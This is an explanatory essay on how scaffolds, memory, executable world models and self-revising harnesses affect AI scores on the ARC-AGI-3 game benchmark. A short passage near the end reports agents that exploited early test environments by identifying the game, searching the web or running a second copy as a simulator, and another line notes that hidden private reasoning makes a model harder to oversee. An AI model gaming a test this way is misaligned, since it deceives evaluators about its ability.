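GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that ARC Prize tested in September 2026, kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand that it made up during play. In the game s5i5, one line listed which spot on the screen to select for each of three operations, and another listed, in order, the steps for lengthening and shortening coloured parts. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but thought Astra's were unusually precise and dense.

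Notes fail when the model writes down something false, because at later steps the false note looks the same as a true one. The first level of the game ka59 was forgiving, and Opus 4.7 solved it in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but by then Opus had settled on the rule that it should click each target to fill it. It never recovered, and scored about 2% on the game. ARC Prize concluded that models carry their misconceptions into the next level unless something checks why they won the previous one. Here the checker correctly reported that the level was complete, but it did not test whether Opus's theory was right.

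ARC Prize found these failures by having coding agents compare each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person then checked the findings. This method is good at finding where a model went wrong, but less good at showing whether a better memory would have prevented the mistakes, since nobody replayed the same games with a different scaffold.

### Stores of past solutions and skills

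A store outside the conversation can hold far more than the context window, because the scaffold looks up only what seems relevant and adds it to the input. The best-known early example is Voyager, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing programs. When a program worked, Voyager saved it in a skill library with a description. For a new task, it searched the library for the descriptions closest to the task and put the matching programs in the prompt, so new programs could call old ones.

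Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a more recent scaffold in which the model stores memories and writes reusable skills while it plays. In tests on Pokémon Red and Emerald, the system started without memories, hand-made tools or game-specific scaffolding, and reached early and middle milestones. Any skills it had stored by the end therefore came from play, not from the engineers.

A store can also hold the history of the task. According to ARC Prize (2026), the winner of ARC-AGI-3's first milestone prize is a small open-source model that writes and runs Python in a live session and keeps the state of the game in variables. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, records every move in a log file that the model can consult when it plans. Its makers cite research in which a model that retrieved only the relevant parts of such a log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens (the word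 fragments that models read and write) than two specialized scaffolds with similar ARC-AGI-3 scores. They have a product to promote, but the saving is plausible because the model doesn't have to read the whole log.

Retrieval may miss a useful entry because the entry's description uses different words from the new task. The store also keeps solutions that worked by luck, as the teleporting theory did in ka59, and may return them many tasks later, when the circumstances that made them work are gone.

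Agno, another maker of agent software, reports that a small model's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 37.33 to 96.42, and its costs fell to a third, when it could read a store of notes written by a stronger model. If the stronger model took those notes on the same games, the small model was reading a walkthrough. Even if it took them on other games, the notes count as design-time knowledge for the small model. A cleaner test would give a model an empty store, let it fill the store over many tasks, and compare it with the same model without a store on tasks new to both.

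### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

The best evidence on memory within a single task began with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score was disappointing for a model that OpenAI credits with solving a long-standing mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, and with finishing Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers read some of its attempts and saw that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

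They blamed the official scaffold for discarding Sol's reasoning and using a rolling window. Sol could see a record of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and the oldest moves disappeared as the record grew. So in July 2026 OpenAI ran the public games through its own programming interface, kept the private reasoning, and replaced the rolling window with compaction. The limit was now 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, which OpenAI says is nearly the same because almost all of the text consists of grids in which each character is one token.

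Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

The drop in token use is good evidence for OpenAI's explanation. A scaffold that simply made the model think more would have used more tokens, but this one used far fewer, as we would expect if the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. OpenAI says that retaining the model's reasoning shortened its thinking and made its strategies more coherent, and that compaction then raised the score further.

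These results call for some caution because OpenAI tested its own model and had an obvious interest in a higher score. The headline figures combine both settings, so they don't show how much each contributed. They also come from the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on those games with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the semi-private games, so the figures don't support that comparison. It isn't clear which set is harder. The ARC Prize foundation called the public games easier in March but calls them harder in its current testing policy. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, fit its earlier description.

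Chollet more or less accepted OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder, he said that companies could not use scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but could use general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

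### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

In September the foundation ran both conditions itself, on the semi-private games, with GPT-6 Astra. The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the visible notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra these are compaction and the preservation of its private reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read, which also makes the model harder to oversee. Scores and total costs depended on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, as ARC Prize's results show:

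| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

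With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score. ARC Prize's policy is to use single runs without averaging, so the gaps of a point or two in that column may well be noise. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

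This row also complicates OpenAI's explanation from July. If "none" really switches off private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had little or no reasoning to retain, yet the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. At least for Astra, most of that gain would then have to come from compaction, or from some other difference in how the two scaffolds handle the conversation, rather than from retained reasoning.

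Oddly, the model also scored twice as high in the Standard column with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps without private reasoning it works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while on low effort it does some of that work privately and loses it. This is only a guess, and with one run per setting, the 17.5% could be a fluke.

Cost also fell as effort rose throughout the Provider Adapter column, and maximum effort was the cheapest Standard setting, probably because a model that works out the game sooner needs fewer calls. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

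ARC Prize also compared the two harnesses on speed and tokens, using the public and semi-private games at every effort level. The Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster, and used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved. The 55 semi-private games at six levels make 330 combinations, and the Provider Adapter must have finished nearly all of them to score above 96%. Since both harnesses solved only 167 combinations, even with the public games included, the Standard harness must have left about half or more of the semi-private ones unfinished. Its lower scores therefore came partly from games it never won, as well as from slower wins, so the form of the memory often decided whether Astra won at all.

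September's Standard harness may not be the scaffold OpenAI criticised in July. Their main feature is the same, since in both the model loses its private reasoning and keeps visible notes. TNW treats them as the same scaffold and calls the new model's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% the like-for-like comparison. But ARC Prize's description of September's harness doesn't mention a rolling window, and it says the notes last throughout the game, which a plain rolling window wouldn't guarantee. If ARC Prize changed how the harness handles old history, part of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% comes from the scaffold rather than the new model.

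### Whether the memory added an ability or the old set-up hid one

On one reading, the Standard harness kept Astra from using an ability it already had. OpenAI trained its models to work with their reasoning in view, so a scaffold that removes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. The Provider Adapter's features are general and contain no advice about puzzles or games. The human players could remember what they had thought a minute earlier, so a fair comparison should let the model do the same. A person who forgot every plan after each move would play badly too, and we wouldn't conclude that this person couldn't reason.

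On the other reading, the memory is part of the system that has the ability. The weights were the same in both columns, and no single call could have learned a game whose rules can be discovered only by playing it. On this reading, Astra's skill at new games is a case of composition.

Both readings are right, but about different kinds of memory. When the scaffold preserves reasoning, it saves the model from redoing work it is capable of, so the gain is mostly elicitation. When it preserves facts about earlier moves that a rolling window would have deleted, later calls have information that the model couldn't have produced by reasoning, so the gain is composition. The experiments on Sol and Astra changed both kinds of memory at once. A test that kept the entire history in the input and dropped only the reasoning could separate their effects. If the score stayed low, the problem would be repeated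 reasoning, and if it rose close to the Provider Adapter's, the problem would be lost information.

The engineers did not supply the answers in either case. This is the main difference between these two settings and the scaffold that replays human solutions, and it makes the Astra result unusually strong evidence that an ordinary loop can turn a fixed model into something that learns within a task. TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. But OpenAI sells access to the settings along with the model, so customers can assemble the same system by following the documentation.

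ARC Prize decided to report both conditions from then on because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same interface, and the foundation believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently) should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. This is a reasonable compromise, although neither condition is neutral, because the same interface can handicap a model trained for a different one, and different interfaces make it hard to tell which company has the better model.

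### Whether notes can replace learning in the weights

None of these forms of memory changes the model's weights. Some people who follow the field think the ability to learn by updating them is the most important thing language models still lack. They argue that notes can remind a model of information but can't improve its skill the way practice improves a person's. A common comparison is with teaching someone the saxophone by giving them a long written summary of your own lessons, which would leave out much of what a player knows because nobody can write it down.

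Another argument is that forgetting limits models on long tasks. When people fail at a step, they tend to try again until they can do it nearly every time, so their chance of finishing the task keeps rising with time. Models seem to reach a point beyond which more time doesn't help. On this view, insights come from building on many small successes, so a system that keeps forgetting those won't reach larger ones. Longer context windows can't be relied on to fix this, because the memory chips behind them aren't improving as quickly as the windows have grown since 2019.

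Some sceptics doubt that learning in the weights would help either. They argue that today's training methods need many examples to teach a concept that a person learns from a few, and that updating the weights continually would only bring the same slow learning into everyday use. They also think people overestimate what a missing part such as memory would add to a model, because they assume it would help the model as much as it helps them. But human memory helps a mind that can already form new concepts quickly, and the model may lack that ability.

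The sceptics' opponents reply that models may learn poorly from few examples because companies have had little need to improve this. In the BabyLM research contest, models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters while growing up reached about the language ability of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on far more. GPT-2 is a weak model, so this shows only that the inefficiency can be reduced.

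The game results count against the strongest versions of these arguments. Sol's score nearly tripled with memory, whereas a sceptic who thought memory would add little to a model without deeper machinery should have expected Sol and Astra to gain little. One of the standard examples of the memory problem, a model going round in circles in Pokémon, is also less convincing now that OpenAI reports Sol finished FireRed from the screen images alone.

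But the games test only a small part of what the critics have in mind. The rules of a game can be written down in a few lines, as Astra did, unlike the skill of playing the saxophone. The notes in the Standard harness also last for only one game. A person who had played 54 of these games would probably start the 55th with better habits, but the scores don't measure whether Astra would.

A model also has to reread its notes and apply each rule afresh on every call, which it doesn't have to do with a practised skill. If it carries 10,000 tokens of notes through 1,000 calls, it reads ten million tokens of them. But a system can easily copy notes to another model, as Agno did, or delete a bad one without affecting anything else. Both are hard to do with something a network has learned in its weights.

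## Exploring, testing and writing code in an unfamiliar environment

If a model writes a rule as a program instead of a note, a computer can apply the rule thousands of times without calling the model again.

The model runs programs through *tool calls*. The scaffold lists the available tools and their arguments in the model's input. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments as text in an agreed format. The scaffold then runs the tool and adds the output to the input of the next model call. In coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the tools mainly give the model access to a set of files and a command line, so it can run any program it writes.

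A model that writes a game's rules as code has to get each rule right only once. In one level of the game LS20, a search program examined 2,496 positions before it found a route to the end. If a model had instead imagined one move for each position in text, and got each one right 99.9% of the time, it would have had about an 8% chance of making no mistakes. A wrong rule in code is wrong every time, though, so the system also needs a way to test it.

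Researchers had already tried pairing a model with exact software. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues argued that language models can't plan reliably or check their own plans. In their LLM-Modulo proposal, the model suggests a plan, external programs criticize it, and the model uses the criticisms to revise it. In an older system called LLM+P, the model only translates a problem into formal language, and a conventional planner solves it (Rodionov, 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*). People have to give LLM+P a description of what each action requires and does. In ARC-AGI-3 nobody supplies that description, so a system has to discover the rules and write them down itself.

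### The loop

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold of the same name built around an *executable world model*, a program written during the task that predicts what each action will do. The scaffold provides a workspace of files and a few special tools, and the language model chooses when to use them.

The model starts by writing code that turns the screen, a grid of coloured cells, into objects such as a player, walls and a key. It then writes rules for how each action changes them. In slightly simplified notation, the program P computes

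(predicted next screen, new z) = P(z, current screen, action)

where z is whatever the program has to remember because the screen doesn't show it, such as which fuel stations the player has already used up.

The scaffold then gives P every screen and action recorded so far in the game and compares each prediction with what happened. P passes only if every prediction matches. Program search uses a similar check, but a grid puzzle comes with about three examples that someone else chose, while a player of these games gets a new example with every move and can choose moves that test a doubtful rule.

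Once P predicts well, the scaffold can feed P's predictions back into it to try out sequences of moves without making them in the game. Breadth-first search, a common method, tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on, so the first route it finds is also the shortest. RHAE doesn't count these simulated moves. The model can also give the search a different target, such as reaching a place where it can test a rule.

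Finally, the scaffold carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each real screen with the predicted one. While they match, it continues without calling the model. At the first mismatch, it drops the rest of the plan and sends the unexpected screen to the model, which repairs the program.

In LS20, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. During the third level, Schema's program predicted that the symbol, a key, would stay orange after a certain move, but it turned blue because the player had touched an object that changes its colour. The program had predicted 138 of the 139 recorded moves correctly, and the replay tool returned the failing move with the screens before and after it. After the model added the missing rule, the program predicted all 139 correctly. Breadth-first search inside the repaired program then found a 15-move route to the end of the level.

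### What each part adds

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games in which people needed the most actions, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game. The full scaffold scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model kept its theory in prose, 62.3% without the replay check, 59.2% without the search tools, and 52.4% without the check on each move.

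Removing the check on each move did the most damage because the model carried on with plans that had already gone wrong. In the second level of LS20, it assumed it could reuse fuel stations that work only once, and it made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction before running out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of moves in this condition came after a wrong prediction in the same plan.

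The replay check helps keep the model from losing rules it has already learned. In the mirror game ar25, a version without the check changed its program in a way that improved predictions on the current level but cut agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%. Search helps even when the rules are right. On the fifth level of LS20, a version without search had a program that predicted all 252 recorded moves correctly, but the model took 233 moves to complete the level, compared with 65 for the full version.

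Rodionov's experiment makes the program itself look less important. It compared four sets of instructions for a Codex agent on the 25 public games. The first asked the agent to keep a description of the game in text. The second also required a program that modelled the game, the third added regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth added exact replay checks with ready-made templates and checking programs. The scores were:

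| Model and reasoning effort | Text description | Program required | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Merely requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with replay checks always scored highest, though sometimes only barely, and its token costs, as Rodionov measured them, were 1.8 to 3.3 times those of the text version. A better model or more reasoning usually raised the score more than any change of instructions. When Rodionov repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, on a slightly updated scaffold, the text and checked versions both finished all 183 levels, scoring 96.0% and 98.8%.

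These results conflict with Schema's less than they seem to. Rodionov's text agents could still run Python and write small programs when they needed them, but they didn't have to maintain a full simulator. In Schema, the tools for replay, search and checked moves all work on the program, so replacing it with prose probably disabled most of them too. Both experiments suggest that checking a theory against the record helps. They differ on whether the theory has to be a permanent program, and a strong model seems able to decide that for itself.

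A program that passes every replay can still be wrong, because the record covers only what the player has tried, just as a wrong program can pass a grid puzzle's examples. An agent can then get stuck exploring the consequences of a wrong idea. In one of Rodionov's runs, the checked version scored 4.8% on r11l, a game that every human tester finished. The same version and model scored 85.9% on it with less reasoning effort.

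### Tools the model makes for itself

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried giving the model as little structure as possible. Their scaffold writes every screen, plan and action to a log file, which the model searches with ordinary coding tools. The prompt has about 30 lines, compared with about 600 for the agent that Rodionov (2026) describes in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. With GPT-5.5 and 500 actions per game, PRO-LONG scored 41.2% on the public games, while Rodionov's agent scored 45.1% and used far more tokens.

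Fox and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 its tools one at a time. When it could only read the log, it scored 23.1%. Text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and the ability to write and edit files to 41.2%. The same coding agent with all its tools but no log scored 24.0%. The agent therefore scored about the same with either the log or code alone, and much higher with both. This fits composition, because the gain depends on the loop between recorded evidence and the programs that analyse it.

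Models often write a world model when using PRO-LONG, although it doesn't require one. In the game m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that simulated how the blocks move, extended it when later levels added switches, and used breadth-first search over the positions of both blocks to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without a log averaged 34.2%.

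ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, and described the tools Astra wrote for tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with `maze_solver.py` for navigation, then put the rules for fighting guards into `combat_solver.py` and the movements of the patrols into `patrol_solver.py`. It also wrote `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen, a check that Schema's designers built into their agent.

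A made-up maze shows why the solver has to track more as the game gets more complex. If the maze has 200 open squares and only the player's position matters, there are 200 situations to search. Adding three guards that the player can defeat raises this to 200 × 8 = 1,600, because the program has to record which guards are left. Adding a patrol that repeats its route every ten moves raises it to 16,000. A computer can search these almost instantly, but the program has to include the right variables, or it could, for example, plan a route into the patrol.

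Finding those variables requires fluid intelligence, unlike the search that follows. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so PRO-LONG's results measure the model and its tools together.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Schema's makers announced their first results in July 2026. Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the announcement as quoted by the Hacker News user westurner. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* reports that an off-the-shelf Claude Code agent with the same two Claude models scored 42.83%. Schema's makers measured their own scores, and ARC Prize had not verified them.

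The 99% also includes some selection, because Schema's makers played each game up to twice and kept the better result, as Fox and colleagues report. In PRO-LONG's own runs with Fable 5, keeping the better of two runs raised the single-run score only from 94.6% to at least 97.4%, so selection can't explain a gap of 56 points. The action limit matters more. The retained Schema runs used up to 3,000 actions, and when Fox and colleagues rescored them with a limit of 500 actions per game, the score fell to 84.4%. The retained runs cost $6,447.

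In September the team reported each model separately, which makes the comparison cleaner:

| Model | Standard coding agent | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |

The standard agents, Claude Code and Codex, could also keep notes and run code, so the added 34 to 41 points come from Schema's tools and instructions, not from access to a computer. In the benchmark's basic scaffold, which has no tools, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right scaffold to elicit what they know. But the system could only learn what the coloured object in LS20 does by playing, so the loop of exploring and testing also contributed.

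NVIDIA reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and a scaffold called AVO. The system finished all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, about 39% of the human baseline of 17,135 that Rodionov gives. AVO has no layer for building world models. The model reads the screen as text and acts, a memory store keeps its findings, and a supervising agent steps in when progress stalls. *Tycho* (2026), which describes a scaffold built on executable models, compares this direct approach to transduction, in which the model goes from observations to an action without first writing down a reusable rule.

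NVIDIA originally built AVO to speed up programs that run on graphics chips, and in one project it worked for seven days and tried more than 500 ideas. Because its memory and supervision came from a different kind of work, AVO is better evidence for a general loop than a scaffold designed for these games would be, although its interface borrowed ideas from VISTA, another ARC-AGI-3 scaffold. According to the post's subtitle, AVO raised Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but according to the text, the two figures don't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning settings and test set-ups differed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also lists the 30.16% as a high-effort result, and that run used the semi-private games.

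Strands Agents makes the same comparison for its own score of 99.95% with Opus 5. It used PRO-LONG's log with basic tools for files and commands, and the model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games, about 29 per game. The published code creates a new agent each time it needs a plan, so the agent could use what the model had learned earlier only if it was saved in the files.

The first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, which closed on June 30, went to systems that played hidden games using much smaller open models. The winner was The Duck from Tufa Labs, the Python-writing system described earlier, running Qwen 3.6 27B. The Duck deletes its oldest messages to make room for new ones, and Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse. The second and third entries, Reki and forge, used Gemma-4-31B and wrote no code. They showed the model pictures of the board, and it replied with a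 short list of moves. Reki also stops the model from clicking on any type of object that has never responded. The forge entry can also generate and rank several candidate moves, but this feature was switched off in its best run.

With models of this size, an entry could win by writing code, but entries could also do well without code. ARC Prize's announcement ranks the entries without giving scores, so it doesn't show how much writing code helped.

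### What the games leave out

The near-perfect scores above all come from the same 25 public games, which the scaffolds' designers could study and which may also have entered a model's training data. According to Zeng and colleagues, the training data of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ends in January 2026 and Sol's in February, before the foundation released the games in March. Opus 5's data runs to May. Prior exposure in training is therefore a more serious worry for AVO and Strands than for Schema. But Astra, with its earlier reasoning preserved, also scored nearly perfectly on the semi-private games, so a model in a loop can reach such scores on games that aren't public.

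Tools also create new ways to cheat. Rodionov reports that early versions of the test environment let an agent identify the game, search the web, or start a second copy of the game to use as a simulator. In one case an agent clearly got information it shouldn't have had, and in another an agent apparently used a second copy. Rodionov discarded those results, removed the game's name from everything the agent could see, and cut off general internet access.

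Schema's prompts may contain no game rules, but its designers knew when they built it that a simulator, a replay check and a search would suit this benchmark. One way to test whether the scaffold suits only these games is to try it on others, and Zeng and colleagues tried two.

Other researchers published DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, in August 2026. In one game, the player asks whether certain strings of letters satisfy the rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. With the basic scaffold, Astra won 11, 16 and 19 of the 21 public games at medium, high and maximum reasoning effort. With Schema, it won 19, 20 and 21. DiG-bench appeared after Schema's first version, so the original design can't have been fitted to it, though the team could have made changes before September. Schema's advantage shrinks as the model reasons more, which suggests that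 the model could do some of Schema's work alone.

MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to collect. Schema with Astra collected 33 gems in 27,819 actions. That is slightly more gems than the median of the top 50 human players, who averaged about 66,000 actions. When the standard Codex agent stopped, it had 23 gems, and Schema had 30 at the same point. Around action 2,600, Schema worked out that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the scaffold had shortened the conversation at least 20 times, Schema applied the rule to a new ice maze and found a 38-move route, with every prediction correct. This is some evidence that a program can preserve a skill better than the notes discussed earlier, although this skill is easy to write down.

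The loop also depends heavily on the games being deterministic. If actions had their usual effect only 90% of the time, a correct program that always predicted the usual effect would have less than a one in a million chance of matching 139 recorded moves in a row. The replay check would reject it, and the model might add false rules to explain the random mismatches. Researchers have built programs that predict probabilities instead, but checking those takes statistics and many more observations.

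A player can also restart the current level at any time but can't return to a finished one. Each restart counts as an action. Suppose the human baseline is 20 moves, and an agent fails after 15, restarts, and then wins in 20. It has used 36 actions, so it scores (20/36)², or 31%. The benchmark sets no limit on attempts, so an agent can keep learning from failure, but the extra actions lower its score.

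Fox and colleagues also tested PRO-LONG on NetHack, a dungeon adventure game where death is permanent and each new attempt starts from the beginning. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row with the same log and starting conditions. In the first game, the log gave it only a modest advantage over the agent without one, and most of the benefit came after the character had died at least once. By the fifth game, its best result so far averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, on a scale where 100% means certain victory.

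## Systems that rewrite their own scaffold

Schema's designers chose its tools to suit unfamiliar games. Another kind of task would need other tools, and somebody would have to study the system's failures, work out what was missing and change the code. If people do this for every new kind of task, they, rather than the system, are doing the adapting. A system that redesigned its own scaffold would answer at least part of this objection.

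### The outer loop

In the loops described so far, people write the scaffold and the model works inside it. Self-revising systems add an outer loop that changes the scaffold. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides this loop into four stages. The system runs its current scaffold on practice tasks to find recurring failures, proposes changes to the code, tests the changed version, and then deploys it or stores it for later.

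The hard part of diagnosis is telling a fault in the scaffold from a limit of the model. If the model identifies the right fix in its reasoning but the editing tool rejects the format of its edit, the fault is in the scaffold. Shah and Kathrotia think the system should leave the scaffold alone if every tool works and every attempt still fails on the substance of the problem.

One turn of the outer loop, in the notation of *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* by Jens Lehmann and Sahar Vahdati, is

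Hₜ₊₁ = U(M, H_boot, Hₜ, Eₜ)

Hₜ is the current scaffold and Eₜ is the evidence from running it, such as moves, scores and costs. M is the model, which works inside the scaffold and edits it. H_boot is a general coding program that the model uses to read and change files when it edits the scaffold. U is the whole update procedure. Since H_boot and U stay fixed, the system can improve the scaffold it works with but not its method of making improvements.

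In the early 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software, so the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests its rewrites instead. It starts with one coding agent, lets the agent edit its own code, and stores the new versions in an archive from which it picks the next parents. A new version enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent, so a mediocre version can still have a good descendant.

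Agents in this family have invented more precise editing tools and a peer-review step for their own changes, according to Shah and Kathrotia. But the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents were fixed, so people still decided how the search would proceed.

### Building a scaffold and revising it twice

Lehmann and Vahdati tested how well current models do this on ARC-AGI-3. Each model started with an almost empty folder that contained the rules of the interface, a way to call the model, and a price list. The instructions asked the model to write a program that could play any game in the benchmark, and to aim for a high score while spending economically. They recommended no design, and nobody gave the model any advice afterwards.

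The first version of the program only had to run and make moves in two games, and the model could repair it up to ten times if it failed. The program then played five development games. The model received the code, moves, scores and costs, and could revise the program freely. The same steps produced a second revision. Twenty other public games served as held-out tasks, and no model saw anything from them while building or revising its program.

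Each of the nine combinations of model and reasoning effort built a scaffold from scratch three times, giving 27 independent lineages. Each lineage had three versions, making 81 scaffolds, and every scaffold played all 25 games, for a total of 2,025 game evaluations. The whole experiment, including building, revising and repairing the scaffolds, cost at least $18,129 at list prices.

The first versions averaged 24.54% on the held-out games, but one that GPT-6 Astra built scored 97.14%, and none of the three that Claude Sonnet 5 built reached 0.2%. Some models can evidently do the initial engineering without help. Astra's result is weaker evidence for this than its score suggests, because Astra scores 99.9% on the semi-private games with only its maker's general memory features, so it may not need much of a scaffold.

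### The adaptation gap

Two revisions raised the average score on the development games by 8.42 points and on the held-out games by 2.80 points. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference the harness adaptation gap:

8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62 points

About two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore did not carry over to games that the model hadn't studied. The first versions scored about the same on the development games (26.13%) as on the others (24.54%), so the gap arose during revision.

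The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be a small loss or a useful gain. Fifteen lineages improved and twelve got worse. The experiment could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that detecting a three-point gain would take 126 lineages and cost about $85,000. The study therefore shows that two rounds of self-revision are unreliable, but not that self-revision is useless.

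The interval for the gap itself, 1.78 to 9.77, excludes zero, but the gap depends heavily on one game. The average score on r11l, a development game, rose by 18.83 points, and leaving that game out shrinks the gap to 3.02.

A change of a few points in one lineage may be luck. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged scaffold ten times on the held-out games, its score ranged from 43.38% to 55.37%. But the largest changes were real. They picked one lineage that had improved a great deal and one that had deteriorated, and tested the first and last versions of each three more times. On average, the last version scored about 31 points higher than the first in the improved lineage and about 17 points lower in the other.

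In the lineage that improved, GPT-5.6 Sol detected that three development games had hit a 100-decision limit in its own program. It raised the limit to 120, improved its notes on finished levels, and added descriptions of the shapes on the screen. The revision raised the held-out score from 29.24% to 53.56% at almost the same cost per game. The fault was general, so fixing it also helped on games outside the development set.

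In another lineage, Sol at a higher reasoning effort replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls that received only a short notebook. Over the two revisions, the cost fell from $31.39 to $7.18 per game, and the held-out score fell from 43.95% to 21.99%. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the missing context, but the earlier results on memory make it a likely cause. The instruction to economize may have encouraged the switch to separate calls. Across the study, 18 of 27 final versions were cheaper than the first, and only five of those 18 gained more than five points.

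### Choosing a version to keep

The models were free to leave the code alone, but they changed it in all 54 revisions. The smallest revision added or removed 84 lines, and the median was 449. In every revision, the models looked at the record, worked on a problem it showed, and produced a program that passed the checks. However, they couldn't play the games while editing, so they had no score for the new version to compare with the old one, and the procedure deployed the new version regardless.

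Lehmann and Vahdati then tried a simple rule on the finished results, which was to deploy whichever of a lineage's three versions had scored highest on the development games. Their results for the held-out games were:

| Version deployed | Average score | Gain over first version | Lineages better / worse / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 24.54% | 0 | 0 / 0 / 27 |
| Always the last | 27.34% | +2.80 | 15 / 12 / 0 |
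| Highest development score | 29.06% | +4.53 | 13 / 5 / 9 |
| Highest held-out score, chosen in hindsight | 30.66% | +6.13 | 18 / 0 / 9 |

Development scores exaggerate improvement, but they still reveal many bad revisions. Sol's cheap rewrite also lowered the development score, from 37.11% to 31.73%, so the rule went back to the original program and avoided a loss of 21.96 held-out points in that lineage. Averaged over 27 lineages, that is 0.81 points, nearly half of the rule's advantage over always deploying the last version. The advantage therefore depends on avoiding a few large losses. The rule kept the original in nine lineages and cut regressions from twelve to five.

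Lehmann and Vahdati devised the rule after they had seen the held-out scores, so it still needs a test on new lineages. The interval for its gain, 0.81 to 8.68, excludes zero, but the interval for always deploying the last version does not. Scaffolds that people steered do far better. One reached 100% on the public games using Claude Opus 5, while the model's own final versions averaged 39.95% at the same effort.

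### Small edits behind an acceptance test

The system in *Self-Harness* builds a comparison into the loop. It groups failed runs by what the checker rejected and what behaviour led to the failure. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. An edit survives only if the number of passed tasks doesn't fall on either of two sets and rises on at least one. In the paper's terms, the conditions are

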